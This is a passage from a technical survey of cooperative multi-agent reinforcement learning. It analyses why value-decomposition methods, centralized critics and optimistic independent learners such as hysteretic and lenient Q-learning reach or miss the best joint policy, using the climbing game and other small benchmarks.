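where $\bar R_i(a_i)$ is the average reward when agent $i$ plays $a_i$, and $\bar R$ is the average over all the data. (Adding a constant to one agent's values and subtracting it from the other's changes nothing.) Here $a$ averages $(8-12-12)/3=-5.33$, $b$ and $c$ average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. Each agent's value is therefore −3.11 for $a$ and −1.78 for $b$ and $c$. The sum gives −6.22 to the best pair and −3.56 to the four pairs that are worth 0, so the team settles for 0 instead of 8.

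The term $\tfrac12\bar R$ is the same for all of an agent's actions, so VDN ranks them exactly as an IQL agent would if it averaged over the same data. VDN therefore has the same relative overgeneralization. In the climbing game, the best additive fit under uniform data estimates the value of $(c,c)$ at 8.78, when its true payoff is 5, and the value of $(a,a)$ at −9.22, when its true payoff is 11.

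### How the training data change the outcome

If an agent's partner plays $a$ with probability $p$, then $a$ earns $20p-12$ on average and $b$ earns $-12p$, so $a$ is better when $p$ is above 37.5%. With uniform data, $p$ is 33.3%, just below this threshold. If both agents already prefer $a$ and choose at random with probability $\epsilon$, $p$ is $1-2\epsilon/3$, which is above the threshold for any $\epsilon$ below 0.94, so VDN keeps choosing the joint action that pays 8. But if both prefer $b$, $p$ is only $\epsilon/3$, and VDN keeps choosing a joint action that pays 0.

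Wang and colleagues prove the favourable half of this for a broader class of tasks. If the data come from the team's current policy with little exploration, VDN has at least one stable set of values that expresses the optimal policy. This helps a team that starts near the optimum but doesn't bring a team there from elsewhere.

With data from random play, VDN can fail more dramatically. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a team stays in the same state unless both agents choose $b$, which ends the episode with nothing more to earn. If $V>0$ is the current estimate of the state's value, staying is worth $\gamma V$. With two actions and uniform data, $a$ averages $\gamma V$, $b$ averages $\gamma V/2$, and the overall average is $0.75\gamma V$. The best sum therefore gives the pair $(a,a)$

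$$\gamma V+\gamma V-0.75\gamma V=1.25\,\gamma V,$$

more than it is worth. The next estimate of the state's value is $1.25\gamma$ times the last one, so it grows without limit when $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Wang and colleagues built a task with two states in which VDN's values diverge in this way for any $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 1, from any starting values. When they collected the data with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.01, the values stayed stable.

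In an episode with a fixed horizon, the growth must stop at the first time step if each step has its own estimates. But a factor of 1.25 per step would still multiply an estimate by about nine over ten steps.

### QMIX and the condition on greedy actions

VDN's sum is one way to meet a condition called individual-global-max, or IGM, which says that the agents' separate greedy actions together make up the greedy joint action:

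$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

IGM lets agents choose separately and still arrive at the joint action that maximizes $Q_{\text{tot}}$. It also reduces the computation needed for training, since the algorithm can find that action by maximizing for each agent in turn instead of trying every combination. But $Q_{\text{tot}}$ may be wrong, so the action that maximizes it may not be the best one. In the game above, VDN satisfies IGM and still chooses 0.

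QMIX, a later method that Amato describes, replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the agents' values. The mixing weights are never negative, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when any $Q_i$ rises. The weights can also depend on the true state, which the algorithm may use during training. Sums are a special case of this mixing, so QMIX can represent every joint value function that VDN can, as well as others.

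QMIX still cannot represent the game exactly. If an agent ranks $b$ above $a$, switching from $a$ to $b$ must never lower $Q_{\text{tot}}$, whatever the partner does. In the game, this switch raises the reward from −12 to 0 if the partner plays $b$ and lowers it from 8 to −12 if the partner plays $a$. More generally, Amato says QMIX should fail when an agent's best action depends on what teammates do at the same step.

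How badly it fails depends on how the agents rank $a$. The table gives the least-squares fits under uniform data, worked out by hand.

| Joint action | Reward | Best sum (VDN) | Best QMIX fit, both agents rank $a$ last | Best QMIX fit, both agents rank $a$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose $a$ (1 pair) | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| One chooses $a$ (4 pairs) | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses $a$ (4 pairs) | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |
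| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

So QMIX's best fit does choose the 8, by a small margin, but training is unlikely to find it. At the start, the agents' values for the three actions are nearly equal, and the early updates push down the value of $a$ because it has the lowest average reward. Once both agents rank $a$ last, small changes to the fit in the fourth column only increase the error. A QMIX team that learns from uniform data will therefore probably get 0, as VDN does. The values can get stuck in a local optimum of the fitting problem even though the data include every reward.

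### Relaxing the restriction

QTRAN learns an unrestricted value $Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)$ for joint actions next to the sum of the agents' values, plus a correction $V(\mathbf h)$. The corrected sum has to equal $Q$ at the agents' greedy joint action and must not fall below it anywhere else:

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)-Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)+V(\mathbf h)\ \begin{cases}=0 & \text{at the greedy joint action,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

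In the game, agents that value $a$ at 4 and the other actions at 0 satisfy this condition with $V=0$, because their sums of 8, 4 and 0 are never below the corresponding rewards of 8, −12 and 0. Agents that prefer $b$ cannot satisfy it. Their corrected sum must be 0 at $(b,b)$ and no higher at any other pair, so at $(a,a)$ it is at least 8 below the reward.

QTRAN turns these requirements into penalties in the training loss, so a trained network meets them only approximately. Wang and colleagues point out that QTRAN therefore does not strictly guarantee IGM. Amato reports that QTRAN can beat VDN and QMIX on some tasks, but that more recent methods often outperform it.

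Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's restriction but changes how much each error counts. A second, unrestricted network estimates the optimal values. The loss gives full weight to joint actions that look at least as good as expected, and a smaller weight $\alpha$ to the rest. Suppose the best pair in the game has weight 1 and every other pair has weight 0.1. The fit that ranks $a$ first then has a weighted error of 28.8, while the best fit that ranks $a$ last has 115.9, so the loss favors the right answer much more strongly than under equal weights. Amato notes that some weighting always lets the agents recover the optimal policy. An idealized version converges to it when the agents see the state, but the proof doesn't extend to partial observability or to neural networks.

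The weights can also make the method overestimate actions with random rewards. One version gives full weight when the target is above the current estimate and a smaller weight $\alpha$ otherwise. If an action's reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability and $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate settles at $14/1.1\approx12.7$ instead of the true average of 7.

QPLEX can represent any value function that meets IGM. It splits each agent's value into $V_i$, the value of the agent's best action, and an advantage $A_i=Q_i-V_i$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. It then combines them with positive multipliers that depend on the whole joint action:

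$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i V_i+\sum_i\lambda_i(s,\mathbf a)\,A_i.$$

The formula leaves out a state-dependent rescaling of $V_i$ and $A_i$. In the game, let the $V_i$ sum to 8, and let $A_i$ be 0 for $a$ and −1 for $b$ and $c$. When only one agent chooses $a$, a multiplier of 20 on the other agent's advantage gives $8-20=-12$. When neither does, a multiplier of 4 on each advantage gives $8-8=0$. The fit is exact because the multipliers can vary with the joint action.

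*QPLEX* (2020) reports the values that networks learned on this game. QPLEX valued the best pair at 8.0, the mismatches at −12.1 or −12.2, and the other four pairs at 0. QTRAN valued them at 8.0, −12.0 and 0, respectively. Both methods therefore choose the best pair.

### What the richer methods still need

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the complete IGM class converges to the optimal values from any starting point. The theorem requires every joint action to have a positive probability in the data, but the probabilities need not favour the optimum. It also assumes that each round of training finds the best possible fit, which gradient descent on a network may not do. If a QPLEX team currently ranks $b$ first, it cannot value $(a,a)$ above $(b,b)$. The best fit with that ranking values both at 4, so the team has to change the ranking to fit the rewards exactly.

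On longer tasks, the harder requirement is for agents to try the good joint action at all. In the simplified version of box-pushing, two agents that have settled on the small boxes and explore 10% of the time would both reach and push the large box by accident about once in four billion attempts. Under the theorem, this event still has positive probability, but no training run would contain it. A richer value function reduces how often agents must succeed together before they switch to the better joint action, but it does not produce the first success.

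Wang and colleagues also assume that each agent's own observation reveals the full state, which fails on most of the planning benchmarks. In tiger, for example, suppose both agents have listened once and one step is left. If both heard the tiger on the left, the best joint action is to open the right-hand door together. If agent 1 heard it on the left and agent 2 on the right, the best joint action is to listen. Agent 1 has the same local history in both cases, so no $Q_1$ can have a greedy action that matches both. A training algorithm that pools the two sounds would learn the value of joint actions that the agents cannot carry out separately. QPLEX and the other methods have to compromise, and the convergence theorem gives no guarantee about how good the compromise is.

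Implementations also depart from the theory. Amato points out that in common implementations of QPLEX and weighted QMIX, the multipliers or weights depend on the state and not on the agents' histories. Under partial observability, this prevents QPLEX from representing the full IGM class.

### Why a centralized critic gives the same gradient

In an actor-critic method with a centralized critic, each agent keeps its own policy, and a shared critic estimates the value of the joint action from all the agents' histories. Early researchers on these methods expected the critic to help agents learn to cooperate. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proved that, once the critics are accurate, the expected gradient is the same whether they are centralized or decentralized.

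The proof rests on an average. Agent $i$'s gradient with a centralized critic is

$$\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla\log\pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s history and action. For any given $h_i$ and $a_i$, one can therefore average $Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)$ over the teammates' histories and actions first, without changing the result. That average is

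$$\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big]=Q_i(h_i,a_i),$$

which is exactly what an accurate decentralized critic estimates. An independent critic averages over the partner while it learns values. With a centralized critic, the averaging happens while the policies learn.

In the climbing game, a centralized critic soon learns the correct value of 11 for $(a,a)$. But when agent 1 plays $a$ while its partner acts at random, the critic's estimates are 11, −30 and 0 equally often. They average −6.33, so agent 1's policy moves away from $a$, just as it would with its own critic. In the A2C form, the critic estimates the value of a history instead of an action. A one-step game without observations has no history to add to the critic's input, so the centralized and independent versions make identical updates.

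Lyu and colleagues ran the climbing game 50 times with centralized critics and 50 times with decentralized critics, and with both types the agents ended at $(c,c)$, worth 5. That pair is not an equilibrium, so the agents probably stopped exploring too soon to leave it. A single controller that chose both actions always found the best pair, worth 11.

COMA, another method with a centralized critic, compares the value of the joint action with the average value over the agent's own alternatives while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

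$$A_i(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf h,a_i',\mathbf a_{-i}).$$

The subtraction gives each agent credit for its own contribution. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, and the local optima stay where they were.

### What a centralized critic changes

Lyu and colleagues prove that policy updates have at least as much variance with a centralized critic as with an independent one. They illustrate this with a breakfast game in which cereal with milk is worth 3 and cereal with vodka is worth 0. If the partner picks each drink half the time, an accurate independent critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralized critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink, so the policy update varies more from one sample to the next.

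However, a centralized critic is easier to train because it takes the teammates' actions as input, while an independent critic has to relearn its averages over those actions each time a teammate's policy changes. The choice is between the centralized critic's noisier policy updates and the independent critic's less accurate values. Lyu and colleagues found little difference between the two on most of their tasks, and the independent critics were more reliable on several others.

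In one of these tasks, two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. Both types of critic led the agents to the near target. As in boxpushing, the better plan looks worse than it is when a partner is unlikely to take part.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a version of tiger in which opening a door ends the episode. The teams with a centralized critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at the first step, the same poor person-by-person optimum as in the usual version, worth −15 on average. A team that listens twice and then always opens a door, choosing at random if an agent's two sounds disagree, does worse, scoring −16.2. To beat −15, the agents have to learn to wait when their sounds disagree. The teams with independent critics found a policy that scores above −15, and Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the steadier updates of independent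 critics.

The equal-gradient theorem implies that a better critic should hardly raise A2C's score on the mars planning benchmark at horizon 10, where A2C already matched the plain exact search by Sinha and colleagues. At horizon 100, where A2C fell well below the search, more accurate values might recover part of the difference.

### Critics that see only the state

Many implementations give the centralized critic the true state without the agents' histories, because the state is usually shorter and easier to learn from. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias the gradient. Different histories can lead to the same state but leave the agents with different knowledge and different expected rewards, and the critic's value averages over all those histories.

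*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) works through an example with the naive tiger policy above. A critic given only the state assigns joint listening a value of −18.2, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. The true value is −16.2 at the start of an episode. It rises to about 18 after both agents have heard the tiger twice on the left, because after one more round of listening they will open the right-hand door together and almost certainly find the treasure. The critic's estimate doesn't reflect this rise, so it gives agents a poor signal about when gathering information is worthwhile.

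The bias shrinks or disappears when agents don't need memory, as in tasks where they meet at an agreed cell. A state-only critic should therefore hurt performance most on tiger, and much less on mars and boxpushing. The bias can even help by accident. In the 2024 experiments, agents pushed the heavy box to the far target only with the state-only critic.

Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the histories and the state. This keeps the expected gradient correct but adds still more variance, and it usually did at least as well as the alternatives in their tests. It doesn't remove the local optima either. In a recycling task where each robot sees only its own battery, none of the critics they compared led the robots to learn to collect the large items that take two robots. Amato notes that in value decomposition, by contrast, extra state information adds no bias, because the agents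 still choose actions from values based on their histories.

### Tests against a known optimum

Matrix games provide the clearest tests, because the payoff table shows the best joint action. Among recent experiments, Corrado and Hanna's come closest to such a test, because one of their methods, MAPPO, has a centralized critic. But they rescaled the rewards, which removed the misleading averages in some games, so the results from those games do not show whether the critic can overcome them.

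Tests on longer tasks are harder to interpret. Peralez and colleagues compared their planner only with A2C and IQL. The tiger task of Lyu and colleagues ends when a door opens, so its scores can't be compared with the planner's. None of these studies compares VDN, QMIX, QPLEX or a centralized critic with a planner on the seven masplan tasks, so they don't show how much of the learners' shortfall these methods would make up.

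## Which changes to independent learners help, and what do they cost?

Value decomposition and centralized critics need a training phase in which the agents pool their information. Smaller changes alter how an agent learns from a worse-than-expected result, when it updates its policy, how it explores, or which policy it starts from. Most of these help in small games, but each needs either more information than a plain independent learner has or a task with little randomness.

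### Ignoring bad outcomes

An independent learner undervalues the action that the best joint plan needs because its average includes its teammates' mistakes. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a learner that leaves the mistakes out. In their method, distributed Q-learning, an entry changes only if the new result is better:

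$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow\max\Big\{Q_i(h_i,a_i),\ r+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(h_i',b)\Big\}.$$

Every table entry starts at the lowest possible value and can only rise, so a bad result from a partner's random move can't lower it. In the climbing game, agent 1's entries for $a$, $b$ and $c$ end at 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's at 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose $a$.

To handle ties, another rule lets an agent change its preferred action only when it finds a strictly better one. In the penalty game, $(a,a)$ and $(c,c)$ both give a reward of 10. If the agents play $(c,c)$ first, both receive 10 at the same time and switch to $c$. Their value estimates for $a$ later reach 10 too, but neither agent switches back. Training stays fully decentralized and needs no extra information. The method provably finds an optimal joint policy if every agent sees the state and nothing in the task is random.

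Learners that never lower their value estimates fail when rewards are noisy. In the partly noisy climbing game, $(b,b)$ gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 7. Once it gives 14, both agents value $b$ at 14, above the 11 that $a$ reliably gives when both choose it. They then keep choosing $b$, however many zeros follow.

Hidden information has the same effect. In the tiger problem, opening a door earns 20 if both agents open the treasure door, while listening earns at most 9, if only the partner opens it. Distributed Q-learning would therefore open doors at every step without listening first. Even if the agents always chose the same door, they would lose an average of 15 points per step, while a team that only listens loses 2.

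### Learning slowly from bad outcomes

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, kept some of the optimism but let bad results count a little. With $\delta$ for the temporal-difference error, the rule is

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if }\delta\ge 0,\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if }\delta<0,\end{cases}\qquad \alpha>\beta .$$

With $\beta=\alpha$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$ it is distributed Q-learning.

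The ratio $\kappa=\beta/\alpha$ has to serve two purposes, and the partly noisy climbing game shows that they can conflict. With small learning rates, an entry settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. Against a partner that plays at random, agent 1's entries for $a$ and $c$ settle at

$$\frac{11-30\kappa}{1+2\kappa}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5}{1+2\kappa},$$

so $a$ looks better than $c$ only if $\kappa$ is below 0.2. But if both agents have settled on $b$, its entry is $14/(1+\kappa)$, which falls below 11 only if $\kappa$ is above 0.27. No fixed ratio satisfies both conditions. Hysteretic learners can still succeed if they settle on $a$ before a run of lucky results draws them to $b$, which may be why they solved this game in most trials but not all.

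Matignon and colleagues add that the right $\beta$ depends on exploration, since agents need more optimism when their teammates explore more. They also found that hysteretic learners need exploration that fades over time, on a schedule that is hard to choose. The method still did well on some tasks with random events. When two predators had to corner a randomly moving prey, hysteretic learners ended with about 40 captures per trial, compared with about 25 for distributed Q-learners.

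Hysteretic Q-learning is as decentralized as IQL when each agent uses a table. The neural network version needs slightly more coordination. Networks usually train on stored episodes, and if agents sample these independently, they learn from different joint behaviour. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes a fix in which all agents draw the same episode and time step from their separate stores, which requires stores of equal size and a shared random seed.

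### Optimism that wears off

Teammates make most of their mistakes early in training, so an agent could ignore bad results at first and count them later. Lenient Q-learning does this separately for each action. In the version by Wei and Luke, every entry has a temperature $T$, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the agent uses the action. The agent always learns from a good result. It learns from a bad one with probability

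$$1-e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta=1$, this probability is 2% at first, 22% after 500 uses and 95% after 1,000. The temperature also controls exploration. Once an agent's average temperature falls below 2, it stops exploring and always takes the action with the highest entry, which reduces the risk that a stray move destroys a good joint policy.

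In tasks with several steps, an agent visits the early states most often, so their temperatures would fall before later rewards had affected their value estimates. Wei and Luke therefore mix a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the current state's temperature.

They tuned each method for each game, then ran it 10,000 times on that game. The table shows how many runs ended with an optimal policy. In the last game, the agents get misleading averages only because of random state transitions.

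| Game | Plain Q | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Climbing, partly noisy | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,930 |
| Climbing, fully noisy | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 9,016 |
| Several steps, random transitions | 5,337 | 2,272 | 2,737 | 7,332 |

Lenient learning is the most reliable of the four when there is noise, and it also keeps training decentralized. In the last game, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning did worse than plain Q-learning, so optimism can be harmful when the environment is random.

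The best setting of Wei and Luke's main parameter, $\theta$, depends on how noisy the task is, which an agent doesn't know in advance. They describe their method as easy to tune because they rarely changed any other parameter, but they set $\theta$ to $10^7$ for the climbing game, 1,000 for the partly noisy version and 10 for the fully noisy one. At these settings, an agent starts to learn from half of its bad results after roughly 3,900, 2,100 and 1,200 uses of an action, respectively. In the climbing game, performance also fell quickly once the starting values exceeded about 10, because a lenient agent hardly ever lowers a value that starts too high.

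Long histories are also a problem. An agent in the tiger problem can have about 12 million different histories in ten steps, so it reaches most of the later ones only a few times. Their temperatures would stay high, and the agent would treat them much as distributed Q-learning does. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces the table with a neural network and groups similar states so that they share a temperature. In its object-transport tasks, some with noisy rewards, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to learn the best policy. This version assumes that each agent sees the state, but Amato suggests that grouping histories instead should extend it to partial observability.

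An agent can also estimate the noise directly. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, let each agent record the best reward $R_{\max}(a)$ that an action has brought and the frequency $F(a)$ with which it brings it. The agent then ranks actions by

$$E(a)=\big(1-F(a)\big)\,Q(a)+F(a)\,R_{\max}(a).$$

If both agents play $b$ in the partly noisy game, they receive 14 half the time, so $E(b)=0.5\times7+0.5\times14=10.5$. If both play $a$, they receive 11 every time, so $E(a)=11$. The margin is small, but the agents found $(a,a)$ in all 500 trials. In the fully noisy game, where every pair of actions has a random reward, they succeeded in 35% of trials. The method works only in one-step games.

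### Optimism for policy gradients

A2C has no table whose entries can be raised or lowered separately, so optimism has to be built into the objective. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the same exponential average as the risk-seeking planner of Sinha and colleagues, but in a form that separate agents can learn. The value of a joint policy $\pi$ becomes the maximum, over alternative joint policies $\hat\pi$, of the return of $\hat\pi$ minus a penalty for departing from $\pi$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, divided by a parameter $\lambda>0$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty and makes the value more optimistic.

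Each agent scores its own actions by averaging over its teammates' current behaviour:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[e^{\lambda Q(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})}\Big].$$

It then moves its action probabilities in the direction of these scores, with step size $\eta$, and projects the result back onto valid probabilities:

$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\Big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i(s,\cdot)\Big).$$

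In the climbing game with $\lambda=0.1$ and a random partner, these scores, converted back to units of reward, are 3.0 for $a$, 2.6 for $b$ and 2.0 for $c$, so agent 1 starts by moving towards $a$. With $\lambda$ below about 0.08, it would still prefer $c$.

The paper tests the update with exact values on a small grid task. Two agents each occupy one of four positions on a ring and can stay or move one position at each step. The team earns the highest reward when both are at position 2, but loses 10 if one strays to position 1 or 3. Both agents staying at position 4 is a safer but worse equilibrium. The ordinary update led the team to spend most of its time at position 4, while the optimistic one led it to position 2. The evidence is a set of maps of how often the team visits each state, and the paper gives no success rate over different starting policies.

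In the other experiment, two agents learned from samples to keep a ball centred on a table that they tilt together. Over ten seeds, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, hysteretic Q-learning 167.9 and plain Q-learning 167.1. The optimistic setting's gain over plain Q-learning is about 1%, or half the plain learners' standard deviation of 4.1. Plain learners already do well on this task, so it provides little evidence about escaping a poor equilibrium.

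The sampled version keeps training decentralized, but its equations are exact only if transitions are deterministic and each agent sees the state. Random rewards also cause problems because the agent exponentiates the rewards it receives. In the partly noisy climbing game, this raises the score for $b$ against a random partner from 2.6 to 3.8, above the 3.0 for $a$. On the planning benchmarks, a risk-seeking search recovered most of the loss on mars but gained nothing on tiger, so optimistic learners might show the same pattern.

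Optimism also does not remove the poor equilibria. If a policy gives an action zero probability, the penalty for switching to that action is infinite, so a deterministic joint policy has the same value under the optimistic objective as under the ordinary one. The paper proves that, if an episode can start in any state, a deterministic joint policy is a stopping point exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Optimism can enlarge the better equilibrium's basin of attraction, but it cannot move a team that has already converged to the worse one.

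### Updating one agent at a time

Suppose that in the two-action game, where the reward is 2 for $(a,a)$, 6 for $(b,b)$ and −10 for a mismatch, agent 1 plays $a$ and agent 2 plays $b$. Either agent would improve the reward by switching alone. If both switch at once, they mismatch again and still get −10. If they take turns and agent 1 goes first, it switches to $b$. Agent 2, which now has this information, keeps playing $b$, and the team gets 6.

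Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimization (HATRPO) applies this idea to policy gradients. A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, restate the guarantee behind it. For a new joint policy $\tilde\pi$,

$$V(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[L_m-C\,D_m\big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

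$L_m$ is the expected advantage of agent $m$'s new policy, given that agents 1 to $m-1$ have changed theirs and later agents have not. $D_m$ is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between agent $m$'s old and new policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible advantage. The sum is valid because the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into one term per agent, which is the advantage that agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it.

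Each agent in turn picks the policy that maximizes the bracketed expression. Keeping the old policy makes both $L_m$ and $D_m$ zero, so the maximum is never negative and the team's value never falls (monotonic improvement). In the limit, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium the agents reach need not be the best one. In the example above, if agent 2 moves first, it switches to $a$ and the team earns 2. From $(a,a)$, any change by one agent has a negative advantage, so neither agent changes its policy again. The value never fell, but the team is stuck 4 points below the optimum. Moving to $(b,b)$ would require a temporary loss, which the guarantee rules out.

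The method also gives up decentralized training, because all agents use one estimate of the joint advantage and each must know how the agents before it changed their policies. The guarantee assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from data collected under the old policies. To correct for the policy changes, it weights the data by the product of the ratios of new to old action probabilities for every agent that has already updated. Le and Ta construct a one-step game in which the expected product for the $m$-th agent is at least $1.5^{\,m-1}/2$. For the seventeenth of eighteen agents, this lower bound is about 330. In a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints were separate agents, they measured advantage variances as high as a million.

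Their remedy clips the corrected advantage to bound its variance. They prove that the clipped method approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ iterations, and in most of their environments it outperformed the methods they compared it with. On the two-agent planning tasks, the product contains only one ratio, so variance would be a small problem there, but the poor equilibria would remain.

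### Aiming for the best equilibrium

Pareto actor-critic uses the shared reward to choose among equilibria. Each agent updates its policy as though its teammates will respond with the actions that are best for the team. In the climbing game, agent 1 would value $a$ at 11, $b$ at 7 and $c$ at 5, as in distributed Q-learning. Unlike distributed Q-learning, Pareto actor-critic has a critic that learns a value for every joint action and averages the noise for each pair separately. In the partly noisy game, the critic would value $(b,b)$ at 7, so the agents would still choose $a$.

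The critic needs every agent's action during training, so training is centralized, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Hidden information can still mislead the agents. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard one sound and assumes that its partner will open the same door as it does. It then estimates the value of opening as $0.85\times20-0.15\times50=9.5$. If both agents reason this way, they open different doors about a quarter of the time because they heard different sounds, and the true value is about −12.2. Assuming that a partner will do what is best fails when the partner lacks the information to identify the best action.

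Independent learners can reach the best equilibrium without a joint critic in some settings. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives what it describes as the first formal guarantee that independent learners converge to the team optimum in tasks with random transitions. The agents do not observe one another's actions, but each must see the global state. According to Amato, no known multi-agent learning method guarantees convergence to a global optimum under partial observability.

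### Exploring together

The optimistic methods help an agent remember a good joint action, but the team has to try it first. In the simplified box-pushing example, two agents that have settled on the small boxes and make random moves 10% of the time reach and push the large box together about once in four billion attempts. If they instead share a random seed and both act at random throughout the same tenth of the attempts, they push the large box about once in 41,000 attempts. Shared timing also prevents one agent's exploration from disturbing a partner that is trying to carry out the learned plan. This method requires a shared seed and clock, and each agent still has to find its own three moves by chance.

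Corrado and Hanna's central sampling policy chooses which joint actions the team tries. It raised success on a small grid task by 15 percentage points, but it requires control over all agents while they collect data.

Another common approach gives agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the bonus can distract them from the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lets agents seek novelty only if the team's return does not fall. Each agent has a novelty budget, and its policy update uses the smaller of the joint action's task advantage and the novelty gained beyond the budget. The method works with centralized or decentralized critics and beat strong baselines on three suites of simulated tasks.

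The rule suits tasks whose rewards give little guidance, but it is less promising when a safe plan already earns a reward. In the climbing game, a team at $(b,b)$ earns 7. If one agent tries $a$ alone, the reward drops by 37, and the update makes that agent less likely to try $a$ again, however novel the attempt was. The advantage is positive only if both agents switch to $a$ at the same time.

### Starting from a better policy

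If learners end at the equilibrium nearest their starting point, a better start should help. Kraemer and Banerjee tested this in *Informed Initial Policies for Learning in Finite Horizon Dec-POMDPs* on three of the planning tasks, with horizons of two to five steps. Their agents first learn the best fixed sequence of joint actions, ignoring all observations. The agents then take turns learning. One runs Q-learning on its full local history while the other follows a fixed policy, which at first is its own part of that sequence.

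The table gives the average error over 50 runs with the largest training budget, as a percentage of the optimal value. An error above 100% means the average score was negative.

| Task and horizon | Turns, informed start | Turns, partner starts by acting at random | Turns, partner starts with a random fixed policy | Both learn at once (IQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger, 3 | 0% | 105% | 586% | 16% |
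| tiger, 5 | 3% | 120% | 582% | 36% |
| mars, 4 | 7% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| mabc, 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 15% | 3% |

The tiger results can be reconstructed. The optimal value at horizon 3 is 5.19, so an error of 105% means a score of −0.28. A team earns this score when one agent always listens and the other opens a door after two sounds that agree. An agent that learns beside a randomly acting partner hears mostly noise, so its best response is to listen at every step. Its partner then learns when to open doors, and training ends there because each agent had only one turn on this task. One more turn for the first agent would have raised the score to 5.19. The best sequence that ignores observations is also to listen at every step, but starting from it uses no turn. The first learner then learns when to open doors, and the second does the same.

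On tiger, the informed start therefore saved training time rather than avoiding a local optimum. Ordinary IQL was also still improving at horizon 5, where its error fell from 94% after 230,000 episodes to 47% after 6.6 million and 36% after 30 million.

On Mars, by contrast, IQL's error at horizon 3 was 40% after 1.9 million episodes and still 39% after 690 million. This is the clearest evidence that independent learners get stuck at a poor solution on one of the planning tasks, rather than just needing more training. With the informed start and turn-taking, the error fell to 0.2%. A fixed sequence can schedule both rovers to drill at the same step, so the first learner probably already had a drilling partner.

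When both agents learned at once, the informed start helped only on some tasks. At horizon 3 and the largest budget, it cut IQL's error from 16% to 5% on tiger and from 6% to 1% on mabc. On mars at horizon 4, IQL's error was 30% with or without it. Turn-taking was also slow to help there, with the informed team still behind IQL after 9 million episodes but ahead by 17 million.

To learn the starting sequence, agents must tell each other their possible actions and exploration random seeds before training, so that each can work out what the others did. They must also agree on whose turn it is. After that, each agent learns from its own observations and the team reward. The larger obstacle is the number of sequences. Mars has 36 joint actions, which gives about 1.7 million sequences of four steps and $3.7\times10^{15}$ sequences of ten, the shortest horizon at which Peralez and colleagues tested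 their learners.

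## Why does the central planner score higher?

An independent learner must infer the value of its actions from episodes in which its teammates are learning too. The planner of Peralez and colleagues, a variant of oSARSA, uses the model to calculate what a complete set of policies will earn, so it never has to play an episode. This is a large advantage, but the planner can still get stuck, as it does on boxpushing unless ready-made heuristic policies guide its search.

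### The occupancy state

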